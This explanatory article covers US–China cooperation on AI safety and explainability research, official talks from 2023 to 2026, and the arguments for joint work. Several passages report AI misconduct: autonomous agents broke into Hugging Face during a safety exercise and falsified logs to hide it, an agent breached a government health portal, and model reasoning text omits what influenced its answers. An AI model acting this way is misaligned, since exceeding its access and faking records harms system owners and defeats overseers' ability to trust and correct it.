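# Scientific cooperation between rival powers on AI safety and explainability research

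## What cooperation, AI safety and explainability mean

Rival states have sometimes worked together on the dangers of a technology they were competing to master. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods for verifying limits on nuclear explosions while their governments were still in an arms race. States now competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could likewise research together how to make those systems safe and how to explain why they produce their outputs. How far they should go is in dispute, above all between the United States and China, whose governments agreed in September 2026 to open a new official dialogue on AI.

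### Coordination and collaboration

People use the word "cooperation" for anything from signing a declaration to sharing laboratory work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue a common goal independently and in parallel. In collaboration, they pursue a shared goal together.

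Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed around the time of an AI summit in 2024. The signatories reaffirmed their intention to guide AI towards good uses, but the statement did not require them to work together. The example of collaboration is a joint test by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to examine AI models. In 2024 they tested o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, before its release.

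Neither example involves rivals. The United States and Britain are allies, and Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that China did not join the intergovernmental statement at Seoul. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, did sign the companies' pledges at the same summit. Rivals do collaborate, but mostly through individual scientists. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has supplied more foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers than any other country since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

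Scholars in other fields define the three words differently, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that there is little academic consensus. Their distinction between joint and parallel work is still useful here, because joint work can expose each side's people, code and methods to the other, which parallel work mostly doesn't.

### AI safety research

AI safety research is technical work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or loss of human control. An error might be a medical system that misreads a scan. Misuse might be a criminal who gets a model to write an attack on a bank's computers. A recent case of loss of control appears in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which reports that nearly 700 autonomous AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety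 exercise, and then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

"Technical" here means computer science, engineering, mathematics and the like, which leaves out the drafting of laws and treaties. Bucknall and colleagues look at four areas of such work in which cooperation between countries has started or has prominent advocates:

- Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might check whether a model can find security holes in software, or try to trick it into giving dangerous advice.
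- Verification mechanisms are technical procedures by which one party checks another's claim about an AI system or its hardware. Finding out what data a model learned from is an evaluation task. Taking a particular dataset and confirming that the model really did learn from it is verification.
- Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as an agreed definition of an "AI incident" and rules on who must hear about one.
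- Infrastructure is the shared equipment of research. It includes computing clusters and also software such as Inspect, the British institute's toolkit for running evaluations.

Explainability research is not one of the four, so their conclusions about which areas suit rivals do not automatically carry over to it.

Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration has avoided the word "safety". In Chinese, one word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, so a Chinese document on AI *anquan* may deal with accidents, hackers or both.

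### Explainability

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a correct and usable account of why an AI system produced an output. A printout of every calculation inside the system would be correct but useless, and a fluent explanation that people find easy to use can still be wrong.

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence officer uses a language model (a system that reads and generates text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) to process radar reports and recommend whether to fire. A report shows an unidentified aircraft flying towards the base. Its transponder, the radio device that identifies it, is silent. The model recommends firing, and the officer wants to know why.

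The easiest way to explain a model's recommendation uses only the model's input and output. An analyst changes one line of the report given to the model, runs the model again and checks whether the recommendation changes. If it does, that line counts as a reason for the recommendation.

Now suppose the model recommends firing whenever the transponder is silent *or* the aircraft is inbound, and this aircraft meets both conditions. If the analyst changes only the transponder line, the model still recommends firing because of the course, and if the analyst changes only the course, it still recommends firing because of the transponder. The analyst concludes that neither line mattered, even though the recommendation depended entirely on those two lines.

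Changing lines in combination would expose the mistake. But a report with 30 lines has 2³⁰ combinations of lines to keep or change, a little over a billion, so analysts have to sample. Even after a thorough search, two models can give the same answer on every report tried but work quite differently inside, so they may give different answers on the next report.

**From the model's written reasoning.** Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and readers can easily take this text as the explanation. In this case, the text might list the silent transponder, the course and the speed, and end with the conclusion that the aircraft is hostile.

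However, the passage is also model output. Training pushes a model towards text that leads to well-rated answers, but does not guarantee that the text mentions everything that affected the answer. Suppose the file also contained a note from a senior officer who expected an attack that night. The note could shift the recommendation towards firing without appearing in the reasoning. An analyst could discover this by deleting the note and running the model again, but an officer who read only the reasoning would not know. Researchers have found omissions of this kind in real models.

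Outsiders may not see a model's full reasoning text. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that developers now obscure this text, which makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Obscuring the text also deprives anyone studying the model's safety of evidence.

Interpretability is the part of explainability research that studies a model's internal computations directly. As the model processes the report, it carries out a long series of calculations whose intermediate results are lists of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that match something meaningful, such as "a superior expects an attack". They then suppress the pattern and watch whether the recommendation changes.

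In the example, interpretability work could reveal that the senior officer's note tipped the recommendation, even if the written reasoning gave a different explanation. Researchers can mislabel a pattern, or find one route through the model and miss another that does the same job, but their evidence at least comes from the process that produced the recommendation. Because the work is slow, it is likely to help the people deciding whether to field the model more than the officer facing an approaching aircraft.

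Governments have mostly written about transparency, which is easier to achieve than explainability. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, collected in April 2024, and found strong overlap in concern about "limited user transparency". The American standards agency NIST uses "transparency" for the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to a user. A Chinese AI safety standard requires developers to disclose certain background information about their models. But a company could satisfy both and still not know why its model recommended firing, so agreement on disclosure is weak evidence that the two countries would agree on what makes a good explanation.

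### Weights, and who can look inside a model

Who holds the model's weights determines which of these accounts an outsider can produce. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who holds them can run, alter and study the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users can vary the text they send and read the model's replies, along with whatever reasoning the developer chooses to show, but they can't examine the internal computations. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Before K3's planned open release in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) explained that companies and governments could customise the model and run it on their own systems. They could also do interpretability research on it without asking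 Moonshot for anything.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source". A download of the weights does not include the training data or code, which would both help a researcher work out why a model behaves as it does. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without training code and made only four fully open-source.

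Most leading Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. However, the research organisation Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's own service, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight. But gpt-oss-120b was well short of OpenAI's best: it scores about 141 on Epoch's index of overall capability, against 150 for GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released two days later. Across all countries, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

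An American laboratory can study the internals of a leading Chinese model without anyone in China agreeing to it, but a Chinese laboratory has no such access to the strongest American models and would need an American company to grant it. Any proposal for joint interpretability research has to account for this imbalance.

### Tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported one example, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in September 2026.

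Track 2 talks are between people outside government, such as scientists and former officials. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. One meeting produced the Beijing Statement, which set out "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators.

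In Track 1.5 talks, officials, often acting in a private capacity, meet outside experts so that a government can hear an idea without taking a position on it.

The diplomatic track doesn't indicate whether anyone does joint work. The Beijing Statement was coordination, because the scientists agreed on a view but did no work together beyond that. A paper that an American and a Chinese scientist write together is collaboration, and it doesn't require a diplomatic track.

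### Why the United States and China

No other pair of rivals comes close to the United States and China in building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The United States has far more money and hardware, with $285.9 billion of private AI investment against China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures reported in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and roughly 16 times the computing power by 80,000 Hours' estimate. China leads in AI patents and publications. Estimates of the gap between their best models vary. By Epoch AI's index, in data that run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about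 eight months behind in 2026. Yet Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) calls the gap "effectively closed", with an American lead of just 2.7% in March 2026, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the lead at around 3% in October. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2.7% comes from Arena, a ranking built on users' votes between pairs of answers, and voters may see little difference between two models that are months apart on harder tests. In the newest figures, from late November 2026, Tom's Hardware listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation.

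Many researchers want the two countries to do joint research on AI safety, since an accident or a misused model in one can do damage in the other. Opponents want no joint research, because they think it would give a rival capabilities or secrets that matter for national security. Others want the two governments to exchange only warnings and practices. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something close to this in November 2026, in remarks carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He described a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release.

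## Official US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI since 2024, but neither has announced any agreement on joint research. Their known agreements are on coordination: humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the two governments should keep discussing AI's risks and benefits, and they should have a line for warning each other about AI incidents. Some of these promises are in texts that both governments published, but the only source for another, on military decisions, is what one American official told a television interviewer.

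### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. In April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi met in Beijing and announced the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI as part of a five-point consensus. Shine's *China, US reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* describes the consensus, which also included consultations on maritime affairs and contained no agenda for the AI meeting.

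The meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as mismatched and focused on military uses of AI. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Diplomats can agree on a principle without technical help, but a useful conversation about how to test a model for dangerous abilities needs people on both sides who have done such tests.

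The governments held no second round of talks under Biden, but the two presidents made the firmest commitment of the period when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the point on nuclear weapons. Both governments therefore put the pledge in writing, but only in separate accounts of the meeting, and with no reported way to verify it.

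The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing this pledge (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). But BusinessLIVE reports that the talks probably did not cover nuclear decisions, and that Washington had separately spent months pressing Beijing to discuss nuclear arms. The pledge may have resulted more from that pressure than from the AI dialogue.

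The pledge is also narrow because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still sort the radar data that leads a president to make that decision. According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He wants the two countries to work out more detailed controls and bring in other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France.

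### The gap in 2025 and the Beijing summit of May 2026

For two years after Geneva, the governments held no formal talks on AI risks. When President Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025, their deal was about trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies.

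AI came up again at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, but the two governments' accounts differ. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and its spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this on 19 May. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm goods, and two new boards for trade and investment.

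US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* links the new interest to Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic had withheld from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. Among other tensions, the article notes that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and that Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI tool founded in China.

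Bessent described the planned talks as one of the summit's three most important achievements, so their absence from the fact sheet is odd. They were possibly left out because the governments had settled very little beyond agreeing to talk. AI Safety in China noted at the time that the Chinese announcement had no details of scope or content. Bessent suggested that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen.

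### The first session, September 2026

By July, according to Quartz (2026), talks were planned for September with Bessent leading the American side, but the dates, participants and agenda were still open. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that these would be the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade consultations, since the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. The ministry's spokesperson listed points of consensus on tariffs, a trade council and an investment council, but he mentioned the AI dialogue separately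 and gave no result for it.

Berkowitz adds that Bessent focused on creating an incident channel when he met Chinese officials on 19 and 20 September. This is the only public detail about what the American side wanted from the meeting.

Beijing's announcements do not name a separate head for the AI talks, so the Chinese lead is harder to identify. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is in charge of economic and trade affairs with the United States, led China's delegation to the trade consultations and would be a natural counterpart to Bessent on AI too.

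Putting AI under trade officials spared both governments from building a new forum, because Bessent and He already met regularly. But tariffs and chips are also trade matters, and in May Sun had recommended keeping hard questions such as chip exports in separate meetings so that they would not spoil the atmosphere. The arrangement also put ministries that do not test AI models in charge of the talks. The American testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury.

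### The two texts of September 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the evening of the 25th, the White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry released its own list on 26 September, and the state news agency Xinhua published an English version the next day. Li (2026) reproduces the English version in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*.

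The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes what the American side said about AI. KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026) and NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* give matching summaries of what the Chinese side said about it.

| Subject | White House list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), by agreement of both leaders | Artificial intelligence |
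| Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, to exchange views on risks and benefits | China-US AI dialogue, to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Joint research | None | None |

Apart from the name, the lists are nearly the same, and their shared purpose, to "exchange views", is easy to achieve. Neither list includes a definition of an incident, and Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

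The lists differ more on other subjects. For example, the American version is that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, and the Chinese version is that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. On AI, the governments either agreed more closely or had less at stake in the wording.

Both governments also promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Guo later applied the same words to the AI dialogue. Reciprocity could become a practical demand if the talks ever reach technical work. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the scholars in AI Safety in China, wants the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents, but she warns that China would not accept being subjected to review procedures that the United States had defined alone.

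The leaders' spoken remarks were warmer than the written outcomes, at least in Sputnik's account, but added nothing to them. *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), from Sputnik's Chinese service, reports that Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Trump replied that they should keep up their dialogue and strengthen cooperation. Yet AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had written before the summit that both he and China wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

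Separately from the eight Chinese points, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. KBC describes the memorandum's purpose as preventing escalation and does not connect it with AI.

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House went further and said both leaders had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", and that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version.

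The Chinese statement politely respected the US wording, but Beijing did not adopt it. Xi's interpreters kept using the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, a Greek news report. Guo also used the term on 28 September, when he referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

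The next day, Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order covers letters, public statements and policy documents, but not the wording of existing laws. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition, according to Goel's *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'* (2026).

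The dispute over the name could have practical consequences, because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Researchers have used it since the 1990s for machines that do not yet exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Under his definition, the channel for "SI incidents" would cover nothing that any present system could do. In Trump's order, "SI" means AI, so the channel could cover an ordinary language model that breaks into a hospital's computers. This broader reading fits the rest of the American text and the Chinese text. Still, if the legal definition is narrower than "AI", the two governments could disagree about what they had promised to report.

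### November 2026

On 10 November Bessent spoke about the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation. The state outlet Sputnik quotes him as saying "We also expect to exchange best practices" on testing models before release. Testing was not on either list from September. He also hoped to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

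On the American side, Bessent's description of the talks has broadened over time. In May he spoke about keeping models away from non-state actors. After the September summit he said that future discussions could also cover AI agents that nobody can control. By November he had added testing. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) complains that China has not set out a clear public agenda of its own and has left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

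Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year and came three days after Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

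The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that neither government included this in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua's line about human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but too general to confirm it.

Bessent's wording also varied within one interview, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes at length. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

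The first of these rules would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the last would let a general approve an offensive and then leave thousands of targeting decisions to machines. Without a text, there is no way to tell which rule Xi accepted, if any.

The word "involved" is also vague. An air-defence officer who approves a model's recommendation to fire is involved, even if the officer cannot check why the model made it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with humans. He supports the understanding, but wants people to work through concrete cases of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Such cases would suit a joint study, though nobody has reported that the presidents discussed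 one.

The Lima pledge of 2024 remains the stronger commitment, even though it covers much less, because both governments put it in writing and the decision to use a nuclear weapon is easier to identify than a "major" military operation.

Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia had a chance to widen that pledge at a three-way summit on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. This was the kind of occasion Sun had in mind when he proposed bringing other nuclear powers into the pledge. The leaders issued a four-point declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, lists its other subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and legal immunity for state officials, but does not list AI.

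The three governments published similar versions of the declaration that differed mainly in the order of the names, so these rivals can produce a common text when they want one. On AI, Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the APEC summit, he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing it.

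It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place as a separate session. The Korea Times suggested in September that the White House might have meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Neither VOA's report of that meeting nor *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) mentions any other AI session. For comparison, China's Commerce Ministry announced the date and format of the new Board of Trade's first meeting, a video conference on 13 November, and said a working group on agriculture would meet soon.

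Ng expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December. As of late November, that meeting had not yet happened. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States was stripping down the agenda and treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Any result on AI was therefore likely to depend on them.

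### How far the talks are from joint research

The testing exchange that Bessent described is the closest the official talks have come to research. It would still be coordination rather than joint research, because American and Chinese officials could compare how they test models for dangerous abilities without testing any together.

Some Chinese scholars have suggested going slightly further. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises in which the two countries would practise responding to AI risks. A joint exercise would be a modest form of collaboration. Xiao does not speak for the Chinese government, and she calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic.

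The American government is less interested in it. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China, and that experts do not expect the dialogue to cover technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Distrust may be only part of the explanation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that even willing leaders need agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise further work. Without them, a leader's approval "produces a channel rather than a process". The record up to November fits this argument rather well, although Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing the channel.

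## The case for joint safety research

Supporters of joint research think a line for reporting AI incidents is too little. They want American and Chinese scientists to work together on preventing the incidents. Few of them spell out the whole argument, but it has four premises:

1. An AI accident or misuse in one country can harm the other.
2. Neither country can prevent this alone.
3. Some safety knowledge lowers the risk without deciding who wins the competition.
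4. Both sides are more likely to trust methods they have built together.

### From shared danger to joint work

An AI model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks is a danger everywhere, whichever country built it. Other AI failures do only local damage, and each country can handle them through its own laws. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) gives the example of a faulty self-driving car. Failures have already crossed borders on a small scale. VOA reports that Australia alleged that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and such an agent could also breach a Chinese portal.

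A government can regulate its own developers but not its rival's. If American companies train their models to refuse to help make a nerve agent, but an equally capable Chinese model has no such restriction, a terrorist will use the Chinese one. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls this "safety arbitrage" in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview with his colleague Ryan Hass.

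Open-weight models make the problem harder, because users can remove the safeguards without the developer knowing. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, call the security of these models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration.

So each country has an interest in the other's safeguards. But that alone doesn't require joint research, since each could develop safeguards at home and publish them.

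Publishing would make sense only if the knowledge didn't help the rival to catch up or pull ahead. Bucknall and colleagues think some safety research meets this condition. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model probably doesn't make the model more capable. They also suggest that states could share techniques that reliably stop a system from copying itself without approval, if these revealed no commercial or military secrets. Opponents doubt that much useful safety research is so harmless. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that joint work can leak capabilities and secrets or create opportunities for sabotage.

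The premise about trust gives the most support to *joint* research. If the two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs and the United States supplied the measuring device, Chinese officials would wonder whether it also collected secrets or could under-report American computing. They would have less reason to worry if their own engineers had helped design it. Bucknall and colleagues expect joint development to make both sides more willing to use such tools and to help the tools work with each country's hardware. This is plausible, but they cite no AI case in which it has happened.

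The case for joint research is weaker for interpretability. If an American laboratory publishes a method for finding a pattern inside an open-weight model, a Chinese laboratory can download the model and try the method itself, without having to trust the Americans or to have worked with them.

A more practical reason for working together is that testing a model in many languages takes knowledge of many cultures, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. American and Chinese testers could each miss tricks that work only in the other country's slang.

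### Why rivals share technology

Bucknall and colleagues draw on game theory to describe four reasons why rival states cooperate on strategic technology.

The most familiar reason for joint safety research is a risk that no state can manage alone. The United States and China have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrencies, because criminals can move the money out of either country's reach. Criminals who use AI models pose a similar problem.

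A leading state may also give a rival technology because it benefits when the rival has it. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. An American laboratory could likewise share a technique for keeping AI agents under control without requiring a joint project or anything in return.

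Rivals also cooperate for stability. Members of the Open Skies Treaty could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed type and resolution, so each state could reassure the others while limiting what they saw. A verification mechanism for AI might likewise confirm how much computing power a data centre contains without revealing anything else.

Finally, states pool money and expertise for projects that are too expensive for any one of them, such as the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Bucknall and colleagues note, however, that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. The AI equivalent would be a shared computing cluster for safety research. The case for sharing one is weak for the two governments, because the United States can easily pay for its own cluster and the same machines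 could train more capable models. It is stronger for universities, many of which can't afford the computing power needed to work on the largest models.

Of the four, only pooling costs requires doing the work together. The other three can lead to joint research, but states have often acted on them by making a rule, opening a channel or handing over a design.

### What supporters propose

Castro's proposal comes closest to a full programme of joint research. He is a vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, but he published the proposal in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. He would start with shared records of failures, such as a model producing malicious code, so that researchers could compare what went wrong and see where they need new tests. He would then add joint red-team exercises, in which researchers deliberately try to make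 an advanced model do harm. Universities or international bodies could run these with strict protection for intellectual property. He also suggests research on how to stop people from modifying models to get around safeguards, how to detect leaked models and how to judge the security of the computers that host them.

Castro's claim that none of this requires trust is hard to accept for the red-team exercises, because a team that finds a way to get weapons advice out of a model has learned something dangerous. It is even harder to accept for work on the security of host computers, where a list of weaknesses would help a thief. The claim is easier to defend for shared records of failures, since each side could choose which ones to release.

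Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is less specific about joint work. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) lists the limited interpretability of large models, alongside loss of control and false outputs, as a technical risk that neither country can deal with alone. Sun hopes that focusing on such risks will lead the two countries to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He would start with a common way to classify and assess risks. He advises against rushing into technical cooperation on military AI.

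In September Sun added practical details, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). He wants each government to name the departments responsible, the two sides to agree on which incidents require notification, and officials to meet technical experts regularly.

Chan accepts the premises about shared danger but makes more limited proposals. He suggests non-binding guidelines on what frontier models should refuse to do, an emergency hotline, and limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts attackers used and the kinds of groups behind them. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that by October he was recommending "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. These proposals are all forms of coordination, so an American can agree that the two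 countries face a common danger and still stop well short of joint research.

### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues searched more systematically for topics the two countries could discuss. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents line by line in the original languages and labeled 430 passages by the risk or policy each one discussed. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

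They then graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different views. Two of the researchers graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
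| Moderate | Models that are hard to interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; poor cybersecurity; bias; failures in unusual conditions | Adversarial testing; model evaluations; outside audits; watermarking; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Interpretability and explainability share one entry. Documents from both countries call them important, but the American ones express more optimism about using them to govern AI. The Chinese ones more often describe opacity as an inherent problem of AI systems, and SenseTime writes of an "interpretability risk". Siddiqui and colleagues don't take this to mean that Chinese institutions think the problem is unsolvable. Two research teams could easily work together even if they disagreed about their chances of success.

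The entries on transparency are less encouraging. Both countries worry that users know too little about AI systems, but they overlap only weakly on policies that would require more disclosure.

Siddiqui and colleagues make four recommendations. Governments should discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors. Standards bodies should work on the safety of commercial products, not on national security. Industry groups should include Chinese companies in work on labelling AI-generated content. Track 2 meetings should take up newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI systems. All four are for talks, and none mentions interpretability.

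The ranking is a useful guide to what the two sides could discuss without first arguing about definitions, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground isn't necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable.

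### Beijing's official argument

Beijing also bases its case for cooperation on shared danger. When Xi visited Washington in September, he called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. *Imperative to keep door open for dialogue* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, argues that the two leading AI powers share a responsibility beyond improving their own competitiveness, and must talk about safety even when they disagree about other things.

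The Chinese government also argues that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that American technology controls are contrary to cooperation, claims that American supporters of cooperation rarely make. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, supports UN discussions on an international AI institution and opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

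A good argument for the UN's role in making rules is that an AI-designed disease would also affect countries left out of a deal between the United States and China. This argument applies less to research, because only a few countries have laboratories that build frontier models, and a joint test depends more on their scientists than on a UN vote.

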